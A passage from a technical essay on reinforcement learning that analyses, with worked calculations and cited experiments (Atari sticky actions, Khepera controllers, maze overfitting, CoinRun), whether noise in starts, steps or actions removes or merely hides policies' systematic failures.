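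| Treatment of a start that lands beyond the edge | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| The software moves it to the edge | 10.8% |
| The software reflects it back into the range | 10.0% |
| The software draws the noise again | 8.9% |
| The episode runs from there and succeeds | 6.8% |

If the episode starts beyond the edge and fails, the rate is again 10.8%. Only reflection keeps the total unchanged. In an experiment, start noise could therefore appear to reduce failures by a third, or increase them by 8%, purely because of how the code handles out-of-range values.

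An uneven distribution of intended starts can have a much bigger effect. The overall failure rate is the probability that the delivered start lies in the failure region, and noise widens the distribution of delivered starts. Suppose the intended starts for the earlier policy, which fails when $|x| \le 1$, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on the failure region, noise with $\sigma=1$ lowers the failure rate from 68% to 52%. If it is centred at $x=3$, the same noise raises the rate from 2.3% to 7.6%. Engineers usually choose starts that the policy handles well, so I expect increases to be more common.

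 Any such expectation depends on where a team's chosen starts lie relative to the failures, which only a test can establish.

### Shape and dimension

On a line, when the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ equals the failure region's half-width, a start aimed at the centre still fails 68% of the time. With more coordinates, the failure rate depends heavily on the region's shape. Two examples are a ball of radius $r$, which is a compact cluster of failing starts, and a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all starts with the cart left of −0.7. To compare them, we set $\sigma=r$ and aim for either the centre of the ball or a point at depth $r$ inside the half-space.

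| Number of coordinates | Centre of a ball of radius $r$ | Depth $r$ in a half-space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 84% |
| 2 | 39% | 84% |
| 4 | 9% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.017% | 84% |

The start stays in the ball if the noise moves it by less than $r$ in total. Every coordinate adds to the displacement, so its typical length in $d$ dimensions is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. In ten dimensions this is about $3.2\sigma$, which puts the start far outside a ball of radius $\sigma$. The start stays in the half-space with probability $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ in any number of dimensions, because only movement perpendicular to the boundary matters.

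Most simple conditions restrict only a few coordinates. Suppose a Cart Pole policy fails whenever the cart is far enough left and moving left fast enough. With noise added, a start that lies one $\sigma$ inside both limits still fails $0.84^2$, or 71%, of the time, however many other coordinates the state has. The effect of noise therefore depends on the number of coordinates that determine the failure, which may be much smaller than the number in the state.

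*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves general versions of these results for image classifiers. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with its most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, so it involves the same average as $p_\sigma$. With a threshold of one half, a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions disappears once $\sigma$ exceeds $R\sqrt{2/d}$, and often earlier. By the paper's calculations, a ball of radius 1 disappears at $\sigma=0.651$ in 3 dimensions and $0.141$ in 50. A region that extends to infinity but fits inside a half-space, such as a cone, shrinks without disappearing. With two classes, the half-space itself does not shrink.

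The space that one region loses goes to its neighbours. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes bounded regions shrinking while large, unbounded ones expand. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effects on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with classifiers trained without noise. With no noise at test time, accuracy on the worst class was 78%. With noise at $\sigma=0.5$, more than three quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy, while the best class had 98%.

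Noise can shrink a policy's safe region just as easily as its failure region. If a ten-dimensional task has a small ball of safe starts surrounded by failing ones, noise as large as the ball's radius makes even a start at the centre fail 99.98% of the time. Whether noise helps at a particular start depends on whether the safe region or the failure region is the compact one.

These calculations also explain why noise affects block-shaped and point-shaped failures differently. A block several noise widths across keeps a core where failure is almost certain. An isolated failing point in Cart Pole is a tiny ball in four dimensions, and if its radius is a fifth of $\sigma$, a noisy start aimed at its centre fails only about once in 5,000 tries. The noise spreads the ball's failures over the surrounding starts, where nobody could find a useful condition that predicts them. If all of a policy's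 failures were in tiny balls scattered evenly through the space and filling 0.226% of it, start noise would make the policy fail with a probability of about 0.226% from everywhere. The failures would no longer be systematic, in the sense that nobody could predict them, but there would be just as many.

A low failure probability under noise is also weak evidence that failures are far away. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculated the distance from a point to a half-space of errors as $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\mu$ is the error rate under it. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. They found that real image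 classifiers roughly follow this formula, so a neural network's errors can resemble a half-space near a given point even though its full boundary is complicated. The failure regions of policies may not behave the same way, because a policy runs its network hundreds of times per episode, but the formula is still a good reason not to treat a 1% failure rate as a sign of a wide safety margin.

### Three faults in one gridworld

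Start noise changes only the state in which the agent begins. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the environment is deterministic after that, so an agent that enters a loop will stay in it. Step noise can break the loop, but it can also cause accidents that would not have happened without it.

An invented gridworld shows both effects. An agent moves one square per step and has 200 steps to reach the correct exit. Each square has an arrow for the policy's chosen move, and the floor is slippery, so the agent occasionally slips to a neighbouring square. The chance of a slip varies from place to place. The policy has three faults:

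- **A loop.** Two neighbouring squares have arrows that point at each other, so without noise the agent goes back and forth until time runs out. With noise, it has a 0.02 chance per step of slipping onto a path to the correct exit. The probability that it is still in the loop after 200 steps is $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%.
- **The wrong exit.** In one part of the grid, all the arrows lead to an exit that counts as a failure. A slip delays the agent, but the next arrow sends it the same way again.
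- **A cliff-edge path.** One route runs beside a cliff for 20 steps. Without noise the agent never falls. With a 0.5% chance per step of slipping over the edge, it falls with probability $1-0.995^{20}$, or 9.5%.

Noise that almost always gets an agent out of the loop in one set-up may do little in another, because the result depends on the time limit, the distance to the exit and the slip chance. With a limit of 200 steps, an agent that needs 20 steps to reach the exit after leaving the loop has to escape within 180 steps, and it fails to do so 2.6% of the time. If the episode lasted only 50 steps, the agent would still be in the loop at the end 36% of the time. With a slip chance of 0.002 instead of 0.02, it would still be in the loop after 200 steps 67% of the time.

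Suppose the agent is heading for the wrong exit, 30 squares away, and at each step it has a 0.02 probability of slipping one square back. It advances 0.96 squares per step on average, so it arrives after about 31 steps instead of 30. It can reach the correct exit only if slips carry it back to squares whose arrows lead there. If those squares are $k$ steps behind it, the probability of reaching them is at most $(0.02/0.98)^k$, which is 2% for one square, 0.04% for two, and about four in a billion for five. Noise therefore helps a few starts near the border of the bad area and has almost no effect on the rest.

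The cliff-edge path is different because the policy never failed there without noise. Its mistake was to leave no margin, which does no harm without noise. On a path one row further from the edge, the agent would have to slip twice in a row to fall, and the chance of that over 20 steps is about 0.05%.

Suppose 1% of starts lead to the loop, 1% to the wrong exit, and 10% to the cliff-edge path, while the remaining 88% always succeed.

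| | Share of starts | Failures without noise | Failures with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Wrong exit | 1% | 100% | almost 100% |
| Cliff-edge path | 10% | 0% | 9.5% |
| All starts | 100% | 2.00% | 1.97% |

Noise nearly eliminates one fault and creates another, but the overall failure rate barely changes. The failure region shrinks from 2% of starts to 1% if the threshold for failure probability is 0.5, but grows from 2% to 11% if the threshold is 0.05. If twice as many starts had used the cliff-edge path, the overall failure rate would have risen to 2.9%. Unlike start noise, step noise does not conserve the overall failure rate, so it can raise or lower it.

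### How long a loop lasts

In the gridworld, a single slip was enough to leave the loop. But many loops are stable, so the policy returns to them after a small disturbance. Suppose the agent needs several slips in a row to escape, because any ordinary step takes it back into the loop. With a slip chance of 0.02, escape takes 50 steps on average if one slip is enough, 2,550 if it takes two, and about 128,000 if it takes three. An agent that needs two slips has about a 7% chance of escaping within 200 steps.

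Physicists and chemists studied this problem long before learned control policies existed. If a marble sits in a bowl on a shaking table, most shakes move it a little way up the side and it rolls back, but eventually a run of shakes in the same direction throws it out. *Kramers' law* (2011) traces the formula for the average wait before escape to work on chemical reactions by van 't Hoff and Arrhenius, which Eyring and Kramers later refined. The wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, which for the marble is the rim of the bowl. A broader pass at the top of the barrier makes the wait shorter.

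Freidlin–Wentzell theory, named after the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, extends this to systems that have no literal hills and valleys. Let $b(x)$ be the velocity that the system would have at $x$ without noise, and let $\varepsilon$ be the strength of the noise, measured as its variance per unit of time. A path that departs from the natural motion has a cost,

$$I = \frac12\int \left|\dot x_t - b(x_t)\right|^2 dt,$$

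which is zero if the system simply follows its own dynamics. Let $\bar V$ be the lowest cost of any path out of the area that drains into the loop. For weak noise, *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (2026) gives the mean escape time $\tau$ as

$$E[\tau] \approx e^{\bar V/\varepsilon}.$$

Small changes in the noise therefore change the exponential greatly. With $\bar V=1$, it is about 55 at $\varepsilon=0.25$ and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

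The theory also implies that the escape time hardly depends on the start, because the system settles into the loop quickly and stays there for a very long time. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) makes the same point about a particle in a double well, where most of the escape time is spent at the bottom of a well. All starts that lead to the same loop therefore have about the same failure probability. Start noise blurs the edge of a failure region without changing the failure probability summed over all starts, whereas weak step noise lowers the failure probability by a similar amount across the region and leaves most of its edge in place. A condition that predicted the loop without step noise still picks out the right starts, but with lower precision.

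As the noise gets weaker, the system also almost always escapes through the point on the boundary that takes the least push from the noise to reach, though the time of escape is random and roughly exponentially distributed. If the easiest way out of a loop leads over a cliff, an agent that would have stayed stuck in the loop will instead reliably fall off the cliff at an unpredictable time. Escaping a loop is therefore an improvement only if the policy does well from wherever it ends up.

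Most of the theory's simple examples involve escape from a resting point, but it also covers repeated motion. *Quasi-potential Calculation and Minimum Action Method for Limit Cycle* (2018) analyses escape from a stable cycle, such as a robot's repeated useless movement. When noise is weak, the most likely path out has infinite length, which suggests that the system winds around the cycle many times as it drifts away. For systems that jump between separate states, as in a gridworld, *Freidlin-Wentzell solutions of discrete Hamilton Jacobi equations* (2025) treats a version of the theory with exponentially small transition rates.

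Good behaviour can be a stable loop too, and noise eventually ends it in the same way. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) explains that an attracting point no longer holds a system forever once there is any noise, and that each attractor has its own escape time. Imagine a walking robot with two stable behaviours: marching on the spot, which is a failure, and walking forward. Say it costs 1 to get from marching to walking, and 3 to get from walking to a fall. Treating $e^{\bar V/\varepsilon}$ as the mean number of steps gives these figures for a 500-step episode:

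| Noise strength $\varepsilon$ | A marching robot is still marching at the end | A walking robot has fallen by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | almost never |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | almost never | 71% |

At 0.1 the noise is too weak to help, and at 0.5 it ruins the good behaviour. It helps only between these levels, because the bad loop is easier to leave than the good one. If the good loop were easier to leave, any noise strong enough to free the marching robot would also make the walking one fall. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. The standard theorem also assumes that the natural motion varies smoothly with the state, which isn't true of a Cart Pole policy that switches abruptly between full pushes to the left and right. The theory is a better guide to how strongly escape depends on noise than to how many steps escape takes in a particular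 environment.

### Two observations on randomised action choice

Some older results compare policies that choose their actions with and without randomness. This randomness is in the policy rather than the environment, but it has the same effect as action noise if the policy has finished training and reacts only to the current state. If such a policy replaces 5% of its choices with random ones, the game receives the same mixture of actions as if the environment had replaced them.

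A greedy policy always takes the action it rates highest. An $\varepsilon$-greedy policy does the same except that, with a small probability $\varepsilon$ (not the noise strength above), it picks an action at random. Machado and colleagues report, citing two earlier papers, that $\varepsilon$-greedy policies tend to do better than greedy ones on Atari 2600 games played through the Arcade Learning Environment. They add that researchers often keep the randomness on during evaluation for that reason.

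Escape from loops is a plausible explanation, since Atari games are almost entirely deterministic and a greedy policy that returns to the same state will repeat itself. Another possible explanation is that random moves kept the policies in the kinds of situation they had practised, since they had usually trained with $\varepsilon$-greedy choices. Performance was also measured by game score, and Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can score highly by staying in a loop of small rewards. Breaking such a loop would lower the score even if it brought the agent closer to finishing the game.

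The same paper gives a real example of the cliff-edge problem from Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid and can lose a life by hopping off the side. Machado and colleagues warn that replacing actions at random can seriously interfere with a policy in this game. Sticky actions are less dangerous because the agent can choose to do nothing before it lands at the edge, and by then the previous action will probably have stopped repeating. Two kinds of action noise that replace a similar share of actions can therefore cause very different numbers of falls.

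The other result points the opposite way. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated robots and animals on fixed sets of recorded data. Each policy outputs a mixture of five bell curves over possible actions. For evaluation, they turned off the random spread within each curve, so the policy used the curve's central action. They found that this rarely hurt performance. It helped on tasks with few or moderately many action dimensions, though often not by much. It made a large difference for humanoids running through corridors and around obstacles, where the policy controls 56 joint movements and a fall ends the episode.

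Wang and colleagues suggest that very random policies may do worse on these tasks because mistakes are hard to recover from. That fits the cliff-edge fault, because a running humanoid is always close to falling and any random movement could make it fall. In many Atari games, by contrast, a random move does little harm and the agent can carry on.

However, neither result isolates the cause. The Atari policies choose from a short list of buttons and had been trained with random moves, while the robot policies output continuous movements and had learned from recorded data. The comparisons also used average scores or rewards, which cannot distinguish a policy that escaped more loops from one that fell less often. Even the "noise-free" robot policies could choose at random between the centres of their five curves. To identify the cause, an experimenter would have to run one fixed policy from the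 same starting points with and without the randomness, and separately count the episodes that got stuck, went to the wrong place or ended in an accident.

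## Does noise defeat policies that rely on an exactly repeatable world?

Exact repetition can trap a policy in a loop, but some policies succeed only because the world repeats exactly. They score well in a deterministic simulator and fail once anything differs slightly. Noise exposes some of these policies, and training with noise can prevent a learner from producing them. However, some kinds of memorisation persist despite noise, and a learner can come to depend on the noise.

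### Controllers evolved in simulation

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested how noise in a simulator affects controllers that later run on a real robot, the small two-wheeled Khepera. A genetic algorithm evolved the controllers, which were small neural networks. Like reinforcement learning, this method keeps whatever scores well in the simulator, so it has the same weakness.

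The team measured the real robot's sensors and motors and built the simulator from those measurements. They then evolved controllers for two tasks, driving around an arena without hitting anything and approaching a lamp. For each task, they did five runs with no noise, five with the measured noise, and five with twice the measured noise, for 30 runs in all. They gave each controller two scores out of ten, one for its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it.

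| Task | Noise in the simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best average on both measures in both tasks. The averages are weak evidence, since each comes from five subjective marks by the researchers themselves. The researchers' explanations of why particular controllers failed are more convincing.

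One controller evolved without noise always turned through exactly 90 degrees. In the simulator, these turns took it around the arena indefinitely without a collision. Its network was blind on one side, but this did no harm as long as the route never varied. The real Khepera's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it could not settle into the circuit and ended up hitting objects.

Another controller, a light-seeker evolved with doubled noise, came to depend on the excess noise. It scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation but only 2 for its match with the real robot, the lowest match of all 30. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were barely lit, and neither reading was high enough to drive its wheel steadily. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings at once, which moved the robot forward.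 The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

A hypothetical calculation shows why doubling the noise could matter so much. The network read its sensors ten times a second, and each simulated trial lasted 20 seconds. Suppose two sensor readings had to rise at the same time, each by at least two standard deviations of the real noise, and the sensors' noise was independent. This would happen about once every four seconds with doubled noise, but only about once every three minutes with real noise.

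### Noise that is always there

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) explains that a controller can come to depend on anything that stays the same in every trial, including arbitrary details that the programmer had to fill in. Suppose a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13, but the simulator returns 7 every time. A controller can then evolve to rely on a 7 that the real sensor may not return.

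Jakobi's remedy is to vary these arbitrary details from one trial to the next, so that no controller can score reliably while depending on them. Noise within each trial is not enough, because the doubled noise of 1995 was present in every trial and a controller could rely on it like any other fixed feature of the environment. He therefore recommends changing the noise level between trials, which adds a form of layout randomisation to the step noise and observation noise.

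Jakobi tested this method on a Khepera robot that had to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at a junction. His simulator modelled only the corridors properly. At the junction, it produced sensor readings by arbitrary rules that changed from trial to trial. He reports that controllers that scored reliably in this crude simulation behaved very robustly on the real robot. However, no reliable controller evolves if there is too much variation, and the programmer has to identify the arbitrary details before varying them, which Jakobi considers the hardest part.

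### The Brute and sticky actions

Atari 2600 games repeat themselves far more exactly than any robot. The console had no source of randomness, so almost every game starts in the same state and responds identically to the same button presses. An agent can score well by replaying a memorised list of presses. Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute that does this deliberately:

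1. It stores every history it has played in a tree. A history is the full sequence of actions and screens since the start of the game.
2. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to calculate the best score reachable from each point.
3. It follows the best branch found so far, with an occasional random action to extend the tree.

In a deterministic game, the actions determine the screens, so the screens add no information. The Brute never applies what it learned on one screen to a similar one. Even so, in an earlier evaluation that Machado and colleagues cite, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

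Their remedy was sticky actions. If the policy chooses $a_t$, the environment executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed on the previous frame and $\varsigma$ is usually 0.25. A policy that keeps choosing a new action waits a third of a frame on average, or about six milliseconds. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no delay.

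Such small delays are disastrous for the Brute. If a stored sequence contains 20 changes of button, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. A late press usually leads to a history that the Brute has not stored, and it cannot treat the new situation like a familiar one.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two methods that respond to the screen. Deep Q-Networks (DQN) use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, while the study's version of Sarsa(λ) uses a simpler formula based on hand-designed features of the screen. Each agent played 50 million frames. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes, first without noise and then with sticky actions.

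| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Without noise, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. Sticky actions cut the Brute's scores on those games by 96% and 90%, while DQN's score fell 11% on one game and rose 2% on the other. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's performance dropped substantially. This slightly understates the effect on Sarsa(λ), whose scores fell 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders.

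The agents were still learning when they produced these scores, so each pair of numbers compares two training runs. The results therefore show that the Brute cannot learn well with sticky actions, but not what happens when sticky actions are added after a policy has memorised a game.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, had already tested that on 61 games. They added noise only during testing to agents that had memorised deterministic games, and compared them with agents evolved with a random action on 0.5% of frames. Replacing even 0.5% of actions at random drastically reduced the memorising agents' scores. Randomly repeating actions, the forerunner of sticky actions, hurt the memorising agents just as much but had very little effect on the comparison agents. When nothing was random, however, the comparison agents scored lower than the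 memorising agents.

Repeated actions do not affect a policy that always presses the same button, even though it ignores the screen completely. Hausknecht and Stone mention this limitation in a footnote.

### Random starts and random buttons

A tester could instead randomise the start without interfering with the agent's chosen actions, for example by making the agent wait for a random number of frames. When Hausknecht and Stone started games with up to 499 idle actions, the memorising agents' score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero with and without them. However, Machado and colleagues note a drawback of random starts, which is that methods like the Brute still perform well.

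These findings are compatible because Hausknecht and Stone's agents faced the new starts only after they had finished evolving. An algorithm that trains with random starts can store a separate sequence of actions for each one, since the rest of the episode is still deterministic. If an episode begins with between 0 and 30 idle actions, there are at most 31 starts to learn, and the first few screens may be enough to tell them apart. In Freeway, idle actions at the start have no effect. Random starts also leave an agent free to exploit a bug that requires perfectly timed presses, which Machado and colleagues say is possible in Q*bert.

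Replacing some actions with uniformly random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it also harms policies that respond properly to the screen, as in the falls from Q*bert's pyramid described earlier. Suppose a third of the buttons would make the player fall from an edge square, and noise replaces 5% of choices. The chance of a fatal hop is then 1.7% per choice and about 28% over 20 choices made at the edge, however careful the policy is.

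### Agents that memorised mazes

The Brute is easy to detect because it needs an exact sequence. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) examined neural networks whose memorisation was less fragile. Their agents moved through small mazes containing two objects worth +1 each, two worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode. An agent that failed to reach the key within 200 steps lost a point. The best possible score was 2.1.

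Each maze, or level, had a number that kept its layout the same on every visit. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 levels and tested them on levels they had never seen. In a second version, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half in every training level and kept the result fixed for that level. Nothing in the picture then showed which objects gave positive rewards, so an agent could score well in training only by memorising each level. The test levels kept the normal rewards.

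These are the scores for the simplest maze, an open room of 9 × 9 squares. Each score is the average for the three agents that did best in training.

| Training levels | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new levels | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
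| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training score was perfect in every row and did not predict how well the agent would do elsewhere. The agents also memorised 1,000 levels almost perfectly when the rewards were random.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether noise during training would prevent this, using random starting squares, sticky actions with probability 0.25, and both together. Random starts slightly improved scores on new levels, and the other two settings gave similar results. In the open room, agents still learned the random-reward levels almost perfectly. Using both kinds of noise made memorisation harder in rooms with scattered obstacles, but serious overfitting remained in mazes with long tunnels.

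They also tested whether noise could detect overfitting. They trained agents without sticky actions or random starts, then added these while the agents replayed their training levels. In the open room, overfitted agents kept high scores under sticky actions, random starts or both, even though they did badly on new levels.

An agent trained on only 10 tunnel mazes corrected itself when a sticky action pushed it off its route in a familiar maze, and it still collected both good objects. When it started from an unfamiliar square in the same maze, it stayed trapped in a corner until time ran out. Random starts therefore revealed a failure that sticky actions had not. Another agent, trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, handled both kinds of noise because it had learned to navigate while memorising which objects to collect. Zhang and colleagues chose these episodes by hand as representative,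 so the episodes illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

Unlike the Brute, which looks up the whole history, a neural network responds to the current picture. A sticky action moves the agent a square or so, often to a position it already met during training, when it sampled its actions at random. The maze stays the same, so whatever the agent memorised about it still applies. Sticky actions change $Z$, but the tester keeps trying the same values of $x$. The memorising agent fails at other values of $x$, which the tester won't try however much noise is added to $Z$. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate training and test levels even when the environment is noisy.

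In one of their more surprising results, an agent trained on 10 levels still did well with a stickiness of 0.99. But the environment in that version repeated the action the agent had *chosen* one step earlier, so 0.99 amounted to an almost constant one-step delay. When the environment repeated the action it had last *executed*, as in the formula above, it kept executing the initial "stay" and every agent failed. Neither version distinguished the agents that had memorised 10 levels from those that had learned general skills from 10,000.

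### What later benchmarks adopted

These experiments used algorithms that are now old, but the resulting recommendations still shape how researchers test agents. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for Atari experiments, has had sticky actions on by default since version 0.5.0, but not every experiment uses them. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the software now registers two versions of each game. The newer version repeats actions with probability 0.25, and the other, described there as the most popular, uses a probability of zero. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both settings, with zero in some Pong and Freeway experiments and 0.25 in others.

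Newer games may not need added noise to defeat memorisation. *DSLE* (2026), a benchmark based on boss fights in the game Dark Souls, ran the same sequence of actions ten times from one saved game. The fights had diverged by step 12 and lasted between 134 and 200 steps. A memorised sequence of actions could therefore still work for the opening, but not for a whole fight.

### Noisy simulators are still imperfect

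Adding noise to a simulator produces another simulator, which may also differ from reality. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove how general the resulting problem is. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under model $T$, with rewards $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A model $T$ is exploitable, relative to the true environment $T'$, if there are two policies for which

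$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The model ranks the two policies in the wrong order, as could happen with the 90-degree turner and a more careful controller.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy obtained by a small enough change to its action probabilities. The set of all policies that give one action at least 99% probability in every state meets this condition. In any such set, the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true environment does, or unless the model or the true environment gives every policy the same value.

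The theorem covers random models, because $T$ assigns a probability to each possible next state and a deterministic model is a special case. The theorem therefore still applies when step noise is added, so the noise is not a general fix. It helps if it makes the simulator's ranking of policies more accurate, but it can also make the ranking less accurate.

One example in the paper adds uniform noise to a model with three states, a random starting state and $\gamma=0.9$. At each step, the noisy model follows the original with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumps to a random state. The noise preserved the ranking among policies that use the same action probabilities in every state. Since episodes also begin in a random state, a jump works like a restart, after which earlier actions no longer matter. A short calculation shows that the noisy model ranks all policies as the original would with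 $\gamma = 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, falls from 10 steps to 2.7. Such noise can therefore reverse the order of two policies if one gives up reward now for more reward later.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also limit how large the errors can be. Let $h$ be the effective horizon, let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the most by which the two models' probabilities for any set of next states differ. No two policies can then be in the wrong order by more than

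$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

under both models. With $\delta=0.01$, this is 0.83 out of a possible 10 for a horizon of 10 steps, but 50 out of a possible 100 for a horizon of 100. A simulator that is accurate enough for a short task may therefore be a poor guide to a long one.

The theorem proves only that a wrongly ordered pair exists. The difference between the two may be tiny, and a learner may never find such a pair. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions and a policy that sees the full state, so it does not cover observation noise or hidden details that change between episodes, as Jakobi recommended.

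## Does training with noise produce policies without systematic failures?

A policy that trains with noise can come to depend on it, as the light-seeking Khepera did. But a policy can adjust to noise only while it is learning, so noise during training might remove faults that noise after training only makes less consistent. In several experiments, training with noise has made policies fail less often. Researchers who searched for the remaining failures still found many, and some of the clearest occurred under conditions that training had never varied.

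### What a learner gets from noise

Noise during training can take a learner into states it would otherwise rarely practise in, as in the earlier example of the cart that braked too late. But it gives much more practice close to the usual route than far from it. Suppose each push goes wrong with probability 5%, and the cart reaches some dangerous state only if three particular pushes in a row go wrong. With one opportunity for this per episode, the learner sees the dangerous state about once in 8,000 episodes.

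Noise can also make a policy keep a wider margin from hazards. In the earlier gridworld, an agent walking 20 steps along a cliff edge, with a 0.5% chance per step of slipping over, fell 9.5% of the time. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 points for a fall, and a path one row further back takes 22 steps. The edge path is 2 points better without slips, but with them it loses about 29.5 points on average (ignoring the steps that an early fall saves), while the longer path loses just over 22. A learner that maximises its reward will therefore choose the longer path, and the resulting policy stays away from the edge even when the noise is off.

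By the same arithmetic, this may not happen. If the chance of a slip is below about 0.1% per step, the expected penalty from falling is smaller than the penalty for two extra steps, so the best policy stays at the edge and occasionally falls. If a fall loses 10 points instead of 100, the edge path is still better when the chance of a slip is 0.5% per step. Training with noise minimises the total expected penalty, and the policy that does this may fail regularly on a particular path.

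It also matters whether the randomness comes from the environment or from the learner's own exploration. Q-learning and SARSA are two classic algorithms that estimate Q-values. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, each moves its estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r+\gamma Q(s',a'),$$

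where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and, for SARSA, $a'$ is the action the learner actually takes next. If the learner sometimes explores by choosing a random action, SARSA's estimate for a square beside a cliff includes the occasional fatal choice. Q-learning's estimate assumes that the best action will follow. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, recall the textbook result that SARSA learns a safer path along a cliff while Q-learning learns the shortest one. If the floor is slippery instead, the fall is part of the environment's response, and both algorithms take it into account.

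### Random actions in CoinRun

An early test of training noise used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must collect a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles. A program generates the levels, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained on 500 levels solved 99% of them but only 80% of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, agents solved 98% of new ones.

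Cobbe and colleagues then kept the 500 levels and tested two ways of adding randomness. In one, they replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one with some probability at every step (step noise). In the other, they increased a bonus in the reward that encourages the policy to spread its probability over several actions. Each change improved performance on new levels by a similar amount, and both helped more than the standard methods they tried against overfitting, such as penalising large weights or masking random patches of the picture.

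Part of that lead may come from longer training. Agents learned more slowly with the added randomness, so the team trained them for 512 million steps, twice the 256 million used for agents with the penalty on large weights. The team also had little success combining the added randomness with the other methods, for reasons they could not identify, and expected smaller gains in games that are already very random.

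In the mazes described earlier, by contrast, sticky actions and random starts did little to prevent memorisation. Noise may add more variety in CoinRun than in a static maze, because CoinRun levels are full of moving obstacles and a random jump changes what the agent faces next. But a higher success rate on new levels doesn't show whether the remaining failures have anything in common. These tests also couldn't reveal a fault in how the agents treated the coin, because it was at the far right of every test level, as in training.

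### Randomness in the policy

The bonus that Cobbe and colleagues increased is a form of entropy regularisation, which makes the policy random and leaves the environment as it was. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, if the policy chooses evenly among $n$ actions. In the version that Massiani and colleagues study, the learner maximises

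$$\bar G(x,\pi)+\alpha\,\bar S(x,\pi),$$

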